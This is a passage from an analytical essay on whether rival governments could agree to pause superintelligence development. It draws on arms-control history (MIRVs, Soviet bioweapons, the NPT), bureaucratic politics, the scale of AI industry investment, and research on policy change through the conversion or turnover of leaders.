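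In an AI race, the untrustworthy state need not be aggressive. A government that considers loss of control science fiction would also prefer to race while its rival pauses. A useful signal therefore has to be too expensive for a government that doesn't believe in the danger, and the available ones differ a lot in this respect:

- Published limits on training are cheap to announce. Fearon notes that leaders can make a statement costly by creating a domestic political price for breaking it, so a law that courts enforce would say more than a speech. Outsiders would find it harder to judge that price in China.
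- Halting a training run gives up real progress, but a state might halt a run that was failing anyway, or restart it after a few weeks. The signal would mean more if the run was plainly at the frontier and the state dismantled or sold the chips.
- Opening data centres to inspectors costs an honest government some secrecy, and costs a cheat its secret programme. This is the best match for Kydd's condition, because most of the cost falls on the state that is lying.

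### What inspectors could see

Jervis argues that the security dilemma almost disappears when a state can protect itself with weapons that are useless for attack. A peaceful state can then show its intentions by building only those weapons, and others get a warning if it starts building offensive ones. The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is often blurred. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly on one side or the other, even if no exact line could be drawn. Fixed fortifications, for example, cannot occupy a neighbour's territory. Treaties based on the distinction have been rare, though Jervis counts the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among them.

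AI makes peaceful and threatening projects harder to tell apart, because the same chips can be used to train a medical model, build a cyber weapon or move towards superintelligence. Jervis mentions that railways and ports alarm a neighbour more when they have no commercial value, since their only use is then military. A huge data centre without customers might be equally revealing, but a government hiding a programme would make sure its data centre had customers.

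Software research is even harder to observe. A small team using a modest number of chips might find a better training method that fits in a few pages of code. A government could keep to a ban on large training runs while its researchers steadily shortened the time it would need to build superintelligence after leaving the agreement. Its rival would then get less warning, and the loss from pausing alone would gradually rise from 8 points back towards 20. Limits on chips would need to tighten as methods improved, or the agreement would have to cover research too, which is much harder to inspect.

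Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspection. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will spread through the whole economy. But they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites and other intelligence tools could easily spot. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, so a cheat would have to get past them all. Since both sides prefer a mutual pause, these checks only have to make each side confident enough, and the example shows that this can be far short of certainty.

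They wrote this in December 2024, with the caveat that inspection becomes harder if developers can spread training across many sites or need far fewer chips. The line they draw is also hard to apply, because companies train ever more capable commercial models in the same kind of building, and nobody can say in advance which run would produce superintelligence. An agreement would probably have to limit all training above a certain size, including work that both governments value.

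In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues pointed to many new proposals for coordinating a mutual pause, but they still listed the lack of ways to verify AI agreements as a possible obstacle. Detecting that a rival is building very large data centres seems feasible now. But a satellite image does not show what the chips inside are computing, so proving that a site has stopped dangerous training would take the owner's cooperation. Chips that report on their own use could help, but both governments would have to trust the design.

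Inspection can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because a check thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a state needs for its defence. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan knew the strength of its own army much better than Russia did, but could not have convinced Russia of it without giving away its plans. Someone inspecting an AI training cluster might similarly learn how a military system works. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train frontier models separate from those that run military AI. They also think governments would accept some leaks to avoid a race this dangerous, which is plausible for governments that are convinced of the danger.

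### Buying off a follower

A state that is ahead might instead offer its rival technology in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely.) The follower stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the follower keeps advancing but stays the same distance behind. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states, so both are also safer when only one of them does it.

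When the ordinary benefits of AI are small, the deal works as long as the gap is big enough, and a follower that is very far behind may give up even without a deal. When those benefits are larger and much depends on who builds transformative AI first, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In one example, where losing the race harms a state four times as much per period as winning benefits it, the deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. The follower would rather try to overtake if it is one discovery behind, and the leader is too safe to keep sharing if the gap is three or more. If losing harms a state only as much as winning benefits it, the deal fails at any gap, because the leader doesn't fear the race enough to keep sharing to avoid it. If the ordinary benefits of AI are high enough, both states race whatever the gap.

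Sharing technology can sometimes persuade a follower to stop racing when cash would fail, though in other cases only cash works. A follower that takes money and stops research falls further behind every year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower can foresee this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps it close enough to threaten to race again.

Stafford and Trager also find that the deal can survive without perfect inspection. In one variant, the leader cannot see whether the follower is secretly doing research. The follower may still prefer to stay honest if transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because it gets the leader's older discoveries without doing the research itself. The deal is weaker when transformative AI seems close, which is when governments would most want a deal.

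Their historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, several of them capable of building a bomb within years, objected to giving up that option for nothing in return, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The evidence on whether such help prevents proliferation is mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving it are more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the countries that gave up the option of a bomb in 1968 had already lost the race to build it first, while China would be giving up a race that is still open.

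The bargain has a more basic limitation for two governments that fear loss of control, because it removes one competitor without stopping the leader's dangerous work towards transformative AI. The leader could reduce the danger by using the lack of competition to slow down, but the follower would have to trust it to do so. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban on research may be better for the most dangerous technologies. Their model also treats leaving technology exports uncontrolled as a form of sharing. By that reasoning, when Washington lets advanced chips go to China without asking for restraint in return, it gives away something it could have traded.

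### Stopping alone

A government that truly believes the warnings may still race if its rival does. In the example it would, because pausing alone is worth −20 and racing together −5. It would stop whatever its rival did only if it preferred pausing alone to racing together, and accepting that superintelligence is dangerous does not by itself give it that preference.

To pause alone, a government would also have to believe that its own programme would probably go wrong. Leaders can agree that the technology is dangerous and still think that their own scientists are careful enough to avoid the danger. The government would also have to believe that the country could survive defeat and that stopping would reduce the total danger, for instance because the rival would slow down once nobody was chasing it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals have to fear losing control far more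 to pause alone than to keep a mutual pause. The decision is simplest for a leader who is certain that any superintelligence would kill everyone, since there would then be nothing to gain from winning.

A government known to be convinced by the argument could be exploited. Jervis warns that a rival that thinks a state has little choice but to cooperate can threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets more. The risk is greatest if both leaders think the danger comes mainly from haste, and that a single unhurried project would be safe. Each would then want to be the one who continues, and would back down only if sure that the other would not. Looking unworried would help a leader get the other to back down, and Jervis lists pretending not to understand the situation as one tactic. A leader fully convinced by the argument might therefore have good reason to deny it.

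## How agencies and industries keep programmes going

A leader who fears superintelligence and trusts the rival to pause still has to get their own government to stop. The order goes to people who run the programme, supply it or owe their jobs to it, many of whom will not have heard the argument or will not accept it. Most evidence on what happens next comes from weapons programmes, where officials seldom had to defy their leaders openly because they had already influenced what the leaders knew and which options looked possible.

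### Bargaining inside a government

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known case against treating a state as one person. In a 1969 article and a 1971 book, he examined the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

Allison argued that agencies mostly act by routine, so the best guide to what a government will do tomorrow is what its agencies are doing today. He also argued that policy comes out of bargaining among officials who see a problem differently depending on their jobs, and that the result can be something none of them wanted. For example, the US Air Force protested President Kennedy's first budget because its share of military spending had fallen, even though the budget gave it about 4 percent more money.

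During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers wanted to consider a small air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners had classified the missiles as mobile and said that only extensive bombing, with as many as 500 sorties, would work, so the advisers spent the first week choosing without the smaller option. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, and the small strike became a serious option. Kennedy also ordered the Navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time to decide. Allison inferred from the position of the first ship the Navy boarded that it had not moved the blockade, though he admitted that his account was partly speculative.

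Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that Allison's models need substantial reformulation, partly because they neglect hierarchy. For example, a president who bargains with an admiral can also replace the admiral. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that presidents have most power when they set the agenda, choose among options, or deal with crises and other issues of high politics. Bureaucratic politics better explained how mid-level officials behaved and how the government drew up its options.

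A decision to halt AI would be high politics, so a convinced president could probably make it. But officials would draft the options for the president, and enforcing a halt would take years of routine administration after the president's attention had moved on. The US Cabinet was divided over the 2026 appeals to slow AI, so the president might also lack united support at the top.

### Three explanations of nuclear programmes

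Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compares security, domestic politics and norms as explanations of why states start or give up nuclear programmes. He thinks each explains some cases well and others badly. The explanations matter for persuasion because each suggests a different audience for arguments.

According to the security explanation, a state builds nuclear weapons because a rival threatens it and no ally offers reliable protection. If the same applies to AI, useful arguments would convince the head of government and the strategists that the rival is not racing, or that inspectors could catch it cheating. The agencies would matter less, because on this view they follow the leadership once the threat is clear.

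In the domestic politics explanation, laboratory scientists, parts of the armed forces and politicians who would gain from the weapon form a coalition and look for a foreign threat that justifies it. Sagan's main example is India. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, yet India neither rushed to build one nor consistently sought protection from a nuclear power. Its officials argued among themselves. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of estimates that an arsenal would cost $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Shastri compromised by allowing secret preparations for a "peaceful" nuclear explosion. Bhabha's successor stopped them, but after he died in 1971 the scientists who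 wanted a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi, by then prime minister.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Nobody had asked the armed forces how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the test. Public support for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had sunk to a record low, but it rose by a third within a month of the test. Sagan concedes that no firm evidence shows why she approved the test.

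If AI programmes work like this, proving to the coalition that superintelligence is dangerous may achieve little, because its members gain from the work in the meantime. Arguments are more likely to persuade people who pay for the programme and get nothing from it, such as a finance ministry or a rival service that wants the money. Sagan suggests giving such opponents accurate estimates of the costs and the risk of accidents. For the scientists, he suggests an incentive more than an argument, in the form of other research that brings jobs and prestige, like the work the United States funded at Russian weapons laboratories.

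Governments may also want a weapon because they think important modern states have one. France made its first decisions about building a bomb in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis that supposedly taught it not to rely on the United States. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced a similar Soviet threat and did not build one. When a strategist sent President Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France. By the 1990s, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had changed what the bomb stood for. Keeping the Soviet weapons on its territory would have put Ukraine in the company of North Korea and Iraq. Ukraine gave them up, though economic pressure and American money also mattered.

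If a leader pursues AI for prestige, a persuader could try to make reckless AI work look like the behaviour of an outlaw state. The persuader would address scientists and foreign governments as well as the leader, who wants their admiration. This is hard while some of the world's most admired companies are doing the work.

Other researchers think Sagan gives security too little weight. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) concludes from several case studies that security concerns influence both domestic politics and norms, so neither can replace the security explanation. A persuader who is unsure which explanation is right cannot simply use every argument at once, because telling strategists that superintelligence would decide wars also makes the technology more prestigious and gives laboratories a reason to ask for more money.

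### How a programme protects itself

Halting a programme takes money and status from a few people, who notice at once, and makes everyone else slightly safer. Engineers are left with skills that few other employers will pay for, and the head of the agency loses staff and influence. Their opposition may be sincere, since people who have spent twenty years on a system usually believe in it.

Agencies and industries also know more about their programmes than anyone else. Shastri could rebuke legislators for quoting Bhabha's estimates, but Bhabha still ran the organisation that employed the experts. A leader can rely less on such organisations by hiring a separate technical staff, and the civilian experts in the Cuban crisis show how useful one can be. This is harder with AI because many of the people who best understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

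Suppliers need another order before the current one runs out, so they have a reason to propose the next system before anyone asks for it. Milton Leitenberg's case study *The Origin of MIRV* quotes a history of the American submarine missile programme in which, in the summer of 1964, an Air Force contractor proposed a missile whose warheads could each hit a separate target. By November, the Pentagon had told the Navy to include the idea in its next missile. Few people, even inside the programme, understood that the change could let a missile meant for cities attack protected military targets as well, so hardly anyone was in a position to object.

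Allies in the legislature can keep a programme alive after a leader has ended it. Leitenberg describes a sixteen-year fight over a new American bomber, the B-1, which the Air Force and its allies on congressional committees wanted and the defence secretary's staff resisted. President Carter cancelled it, but its supporters could wait for another president, and President Reagan revived it.

But agencies sometimes oppose new weapons. According to the physicist Richard Garwin, who promoted the air-launched cruise missile, the Air Force kept cancelling the missile because it threatened the B-1 bomber. A military service that expects AI to replace its pilots or commanders might likewise help slow it down.

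### Missiles with several warheads

In 1970, the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. As with the hydrogen bomb two decades earlier, experts had warned of the consequences. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows that American officials expected the Soviet Union to follow. In 1969, the US arms control agency predicted that the largest Soviet missile could carry eight warheads by 1978. Once both sides had accurate MIRVs, a few missiles could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos, so each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

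The best time to stop the development of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several independently targeted warheads, was before the tests were complete. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but without inspectors nobody could tell how many warheads a deployed missile carried. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments examined this "point of no return" after hearings in the summer of 1969. Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, had already proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were. By June 1969, the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its land-based missile and planned 21 more within a year.

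The armed forces objected. Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, gave more than a dozen reasons against a pause in testing, among them:

- The Soviet Union might find ways to test MIRVs that American sensors would miss.
- It was building about 300 more missile launchers, and the United States needed MIRVs to cover the new targets.
- It had broken an earlier pause in atmospheric nuclear testing without warning in 1961, and carried out 113 tests within the next year.
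- A ban would limit technology, which was "neither desirable nor feasible".

None of these reasons was about budgets or careers, and some were sensible. Someone arguing for a ban on test flights could have answered the worry about secret tests, since a government advisory committee thought the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. But the objection to any limit on technology would have remained, and it applies equally well to almost any weapon, or to AI.

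The public reasons for MIRVs also changed over time. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* lists five, including the need to get through Soviet missile defences, to cover more targets and to have something to trade in negotiations. A 1972 treaty strictly limited missile defences on both sides, yet the United States kept its MIRVs. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences, though it had been deploying them since 1970. Refuting one argument for a programme may therefore change little if its supporters have others.

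Even officials who wanted restraint found uses for MIRVs. Kieninger describes Robert McNamara, defence secretary until 1968, as an opponent of the programme, but Leitenberg describes him as a strong supporter of developing it. Putting more warheads on each missile helped McNamara resist the Joint Chiefs' demands for more missiles. If Leitenberg is right, MIRVs were partly the result of a bargain meant to limit the arms race.

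The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs on land-based missiles in 1974. That year Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when the American programme went ahead, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) dates the briefing to 3 December. Krepon argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the remark lacked candour, because Kissinger and everyone else involved had known what would happen. The Soviet Union eventually had more than 3,000 warheads on 308 of its largest missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Western strategists thought these could destroy 65 to 80 percent of American silos with over 1,000 left. In 1983, Kissinger wrote that the only real solution was to try to eliminate multiple warheads.

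It is less clear how far the Pentagon forced this outcome. Kissinger's close colleague William Hyland wrote that a ban on MIRVs would have provoked "a bloody fight inside the administration and in the Congress", and he doubted that Nixon could have won it while also limiting missile defences. Krepon gives domestic politics less weight. Nixon angered the same hawks by opening relations with China, and he and Kissinger thought MIRVs were necessary to keep up with the Soviet Union. Kieninger adds that both men wanted to regain nuclear superiority. Nixon already agreed with the Pentagon in 1969, so it did not have to overcome a president who wanted a ban.

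Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, comes closer to being a convinced leader. Kieninger thinks that in 1968 Johnson and his secretary of state were willing to support a ban on MIRVs, but they kept it out of their preparations for talks because they expected outright resistance from the military. They left room to accept a ban once negotiations started. Then Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, the talks did not begin, and Johnson left office. His caution may have been good tactics, but it used up the time when a ban would have been easiest to verify.

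Some observers thought nobody could have stopped MIRVs. The physicist Herbert York, writing in 1972, argued that several independent lines of research led to them, so blocking one would only have sent engineers down another. Leitenberg replies that officials had asked for a missile that could hit more targets, and that deploying it took a further decision. "Technology supplies the means, not the reasons," he writes. On his account, some people could have decided otherwise, even if they were hard to persuade.

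### Biological weapons after the ban

American opponents of MIRVs could at least make their case in Congress and the newspapers. The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret, so nobody could campaign against it publicly, and it grew after the government had promised to end it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its programme just as it joined. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on these weapons under civilian cover. Some of the institutes and factories belonged to the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture, and others to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug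 enterprise. The journalist Judith Miller puts the peak workforce at 40,000 to 65,000.

One explanation is that Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating too. The United States had announced the end of its offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, but the treaty gave Soviet officials no way to check. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the two superpowers had removed on-site inspection from the British draft. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade researching the Soviet programme and interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that they think a false belief about American anthrax weapons may have led to the huge growth of Soviet anthrax work.

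Suspicion only partly explains why the Soviet biological weapons programme lasted. The programme began in the 1920s, and parts of it continued under the Russian Federation into the 1990s, after the Cold War. The Soviet government had also been inventing stories about American germ warfare since 1949, as Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Officials who did not know the stories were false may have taken them as a reason to continue. A large organisation with secret funds had good reason to encourage such fears and very little reason to check whether they were justified.

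An incident in 1990 shows how much control the programme had over what the government said, even when a senior official knew it was false. In May of that year, the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. The accused organisation, Biopreparat, wrote the Soviet denial with the state commission for military industry. According to a CISSM (2013) presentation, when Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov delivered the text to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

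Suspicion and institutional interest probably strengthened each other. Better evidence that the Americans had stopped might have weakened the case for making anthrax weapons. But that evidence would have had to reach the Soviet leadership through the officials who knew most about the subject, whose jobs depended on the threat being real.

### Private companies and the AI build-out

Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, and they spend on a scale few government programmes have matched. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Fortune reported in the same month that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up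 to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total roughly $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

These commitments give lenders, builders, landlords, power companies and anyone whose pension holds the shares a reason to oppose a halt. A company with a 30-year lease owes the rent whether or not the law lets it train larger models. But data centres also run existing models for paying customers, and could keep doing so under a ban on training superintelligence. The spending should therefore create more resistance to a general halt than to a narrow limit on the most advanced training, though investors counting on far more capable systems would oppose both.

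Military demand is small by comparison. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these total at most $800 million, about 0.1% of the $740 billion. The armed forces matter more as advocates, because commanders who rely on a model can tell a president that restricting its successors would weaken the country.

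Intelligence agencies may want to both slow and control some research. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced restrictions on access to their findings but did not announce a pause.

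The industry also spends on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At the 2026 rate, the four big technology companies spend $100 million on capital projects about every 70 minutes, so the industry could afford far more if a halt looked likely. But the industry is not united, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

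### Whether a private programme is easier to stop

AI developed by private companies may still be easier to stop than a secret state programme. A government knows where the companies are. They publish accounts, borrow money and need permits and electricity for their data centres. A legislature could require a licence for large training runs, and a court could order a company to stop one. Biopreparat faced no such checks, and the Soviet government lied to protect it.

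Many of the companies also sell other things. Google could survive on advertising revenue without AI, whereas an institute that makes anthrax weapons would have to find a new purpose if its programme ended. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI and would probably fight harder to keep developing it.

Governments have closed down private industries before. In 2021, China banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and destroyed most of a large industry within months. But Chinese leaders did not think the country's security depended on tutoring companies, and they do regard AI as a source of national power.

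Legal authority over AI companies helps only if a government is willing to use it. The companies can challenge a ban in court, possibly for years, while funding the opponents of the legislators who wrote it. Lawsuits have so far cost them money without stopping their main work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books and kept building more powerful models.

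Officials who come to believe that superintelligence is possible and dangerous might also decide that no private company should have it, and move the research into a classified government programme. The programme's budget would be secret, its staff could not speak publicly, and no shareholders or outside lawsuits could slow it down. Convincing officials that AI is too dangerous for companies, but not that it is too dangerous for the state, could therefore make the research harder to stop.

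## Whether policy changes through new leaders or converted ones

Policy can change through conversion, when a leader changes position while in office, or through turnover, when one leader or governing group replaces another. Persuading the people now in power relies on conversion, but a leader who can't be persuaded may still be succeeded by someone who already accepts the argument. Most research on the US Congress attributes more change to turnover than to conversion, although sitting politicians sometimes move a long way on a single issue. Some of the best-known reversals in security policy required both.

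### Measuring the two

Suppose 100 decision-makers rate their support for restraint from 0 to 100. An election replaces 20 of them with people who are 30 points more favourable, and the other 80 each move 5 points. The average rises by

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 + 4 = 10 points,

so turnover explains 60 percent of the change and conversion 40 percent.

This method tends to overstate the effect of turnover. *How Does Party Position Change Happen?* (Karol 2023) points out that the method assumes those who left would never have changed. If the 20 who left would also have moved 5 points had they stayed, replacing them added only 25 points each. Turnover would then explain 5 of the 10 points.

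Converts' share of the change also doesn't measure their influence, because a single convert who casts the deciding vote or is president can matter more than 20 newcomers.

### What happens in Congress

Political scientists have mostly studied this question in the US Congress, where thousands of recorded votes show which members changed their positions and which left office. Poole (2007), in *Changing minds?*, concluded that members take up a consistent ideological position once elected and keep it.

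Some of that stability comes from the method. The standard scores place members on a line from liberal to conservative according to their votes, and allow each member to move only smoothly over a career. Saunders notes that more flexible versions show real movement. Sean Theriault attributed about a third of the growing gap between the two parties to sitting members who moved and two-thirds to new members who replaced old ones.

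Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, thought votes could mislead for another reason, which is that Congress votes on different questions every year, so members can appear to move when only the questions have changed. They used surveys that asked House candidates much the same questions between 1996 and 2008, and compared the answers of those who responded at least twice. They found no evidence that ideological change among sitting legislators contributed much to the parties' growing apart. The replacement of members explained virtually all of it, mostly because more conservative Republicans succeeded moderate ones.

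The survey may miss some changes of mind, since politicians have good reason to repeat an old answer in public whatever they now think. But turnover also seems to matter when parties come together. *Polarization lost* (2022) examined the 1920s, when the two parties in Congress became less divided, and found that new members contributed more to the change than sitting members who shifted their positions.

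These studies measure a politician's overall ideology. A politician can stay equally liberal for thirty years and still reverse their position on a single issue, such as whether to halt AI development. Karol (2009), in *Party Position Change in American Politics*, treats parties as coalitions of groups that each care intensely about particular policies. When a new group joins, ambitious politicians in the party have a reason to adopt its cause, including those who used to oppose it. Karol found that sitting politicians adapt far more than other researchers had recognised.

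His later article tests this on gay rights. It follows the share of Democrats in Congress who put their names to the main bill against discrimination, first a broad civil rights bill and later a narrower one on employment. These are the contributions to the increase, in percentage points:

| Bill | Sitting members who changed | Replacement | Change in the party's size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
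| Civil rights bill, House, 1975–1992 | 22.6 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 30.8 |
| Civil rights bill, Senate, 1979–1992 | 15.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 22.5 |
| Employment bill, House, 1993–2004 | 16.7 | 16.8 | −4.9 | 28.6 |
| Employment bill, Senate, 1993–2004 | 19.4 | 23.9 | −8.9 | 34.3 |

Karol calculates that conversion accounts for 57 to 73 percent of the total change. For the employment bill, this slightly overstates conversion's share, because replacement contributed at least as much as conversion before he subtracts the effect of the party's shrinking. Conversion contributed much more on the earlier bill, perhaps because the issue was still new. If AI follows the same pattern, politicians should be easier to convert before their positions harden.

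The repeal of the ban on openly gay people serving in the US armed forces shows how a few converts can decide the result. Congress wrote the ban into law in 1993 and repealed it in 2010. Between the two votes, the number of House Democrats voting for the ban fell from 134 to 26, mostly because different people held the seats. In the Senate, the repeal needed 60 votes to end debate and got 63. Seven of the senators who supported repeal had supported the ban in 1993, and the repeal would have failed if four of them had not changed their position.

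Public opinion alone did not produce these conversions. By 2009, 58 percent of Republicans in a Gallup poll wanted to let openly gay people serve in the military, yet only one of the House Republicans who had been in office in both years voted to allow it in 2010. Gay rights supporters were organised within the Democratic Party, while religious conservatives were organised within the Republican Party. A warning about superintelligence may therefore need the support of donors, activists or churches before many politicians find it convincing.

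Politicians can adapt without changing their private beliefs. Barack Obama supported same-sex marriage in 1996, dropped that position as he sought higher office and returned to it in 2012. A senator could support a halt to AI for similar reasons. That support would be enough to pass a law but would not survive a change in the coalition.

### New leaders and new coalitions in foreign policy

A head of government has more freedom than a legislator, particularly in foreign policy. In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015), Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll tested how much a change of leader matters by comparing how countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly from one year to the next. They distinguished new leaders who relied on the same groups in society as their predecessors from those who relied on different ones. In a democracy, a change in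 supporting groups usually means that another party has taken over. Votes shifted most when these groups changed, and this effect was stronger in autocracies.

Promises to allies follow a similar pattern. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines when governments broke alliances before their scheduled end, using alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. Autocracies broke alliances more often when the leader's supporting coalition changed, but such changes had no effect in democracies.

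This seems to be because leaders' interests depend on who keeps them in power. A successor with the same backers has most of the same interests, and so has a reason to leave policy alone. If so, replacing a president who wants to win the AI race with another from the same party would change little unless the party's supporters had also changed.

Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, gives two reasons why foreign policy is steadier in democracies. First, democratic leaders need large coalitions, and large coalitions overlap. Two leaders who each rely on 60 percent of the population must share at least 20 percent of it, whereas two military rulers who each rely on 5 percent may have no supporters in common. Second, legislatures, courts and officials obstruct leaders who want change. President Trump complained about NATO throughout his first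 term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States remained a member.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found the same general pattern for economic sanctions, but in trade a new coalition made change more likely in democracies too. Mattes describes trade as an issue that matters greatly to voters and has clear winners and losers. AI increasingly looks similar, since a halt would hurt chip makers and investors and might please people who fear for their jobs. American AI policy could therefore swing more between parties than American alliances have. But Mattes expected in 2023 that whoever won the next election would keep much the same policy towards China, because China was the main challenger for any president.

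If strategic pressure left governments no choice, it would hardly matter who was in charge. Matthew DiLorenzo and Bryan Rooney found that leader turnover affected UN voting under a wide range of international conditions, according to Old Dominion University's summary of their research. But very little is at stake in a General Assembly vote, so this is weak evidence about decisions that could affect a country's survival. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* is more relevant because it studied rivalries between states. It found that long-running rivalries became much more likely to end when a rival's leader came to depend on a different coalition.

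Sometimes a new leader changes policy in exchange for material benefits. In *Country or leader?*, Dreher and Jensen found that between 1985 and 2008, governments with new rulers sided more with the United States on UN votes that Washington considered important. They found no reliable shift on other votes, and concluded that material gain was the most likely explanation. A new government might likewise support limits on AI in return for chips or aid, and reconsider when these stopped.

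A leader's background can matter as well as the coalition. In *When Leaders Matter* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found that leaders who had once fought in a rebellion were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that former rebels care more about national independence and are less willing to rely on other countries for protection. If so, two leaders could read the same intelligence about a rival and reach different decisions because one of them had fought in a rebellion thirty years earlier. An argument about superintelligence would have to overcome the influence of that experience to persuade the former rebel, but a successor might not share it.

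### Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August, although the United States continued its own, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with President Reagan that eliminated their countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. A year later he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops. His immediate predecessors had done nothing comparable, so the policy seems to have changed because a new leader took over.

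But Gorbachev did not have this programme ready when he took office. Janice Gross Stein's *Political Learning by Doing* (1994) describes him as uncommitted on security because he had spent most of his career in regional politics and agriculture. He wanted to reform the economy and needed calmer relations with the West to do it. That gave him a reason to question old assumptions, consult experts outside the military and try things to see how the Americans responded. On Stein's account, turnover brought in a leader who could be persuaded, and persuasion and experience then shaped his policy.

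Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the change differently. Their *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) argues that the Soviet Union was falling behind economically while carrying a huge military burden, and that it was shut out of the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. They think the new ideas became attractive because the old policy was too expensive, and that this pressure made retrenchment likely and led even many conservatives in Moscow to accept that policy had to change.

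Robert English gives the ideas more weight. His *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) traces how reform-minded Soviet intellectuals developed them over decades. On this view, economic decline made a new policy attractive but did not determine which one, and a different leader could have tightened discipline at home and kept up the confrontation for years. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes one way the ideas reached Gorbachev, through Soviet scientists who had access to him and worked with Western colleagues on arms control. Such people found it hard to get a hearing in the Soviet system, but once they had convinced the leader, he could impose the policy from above.

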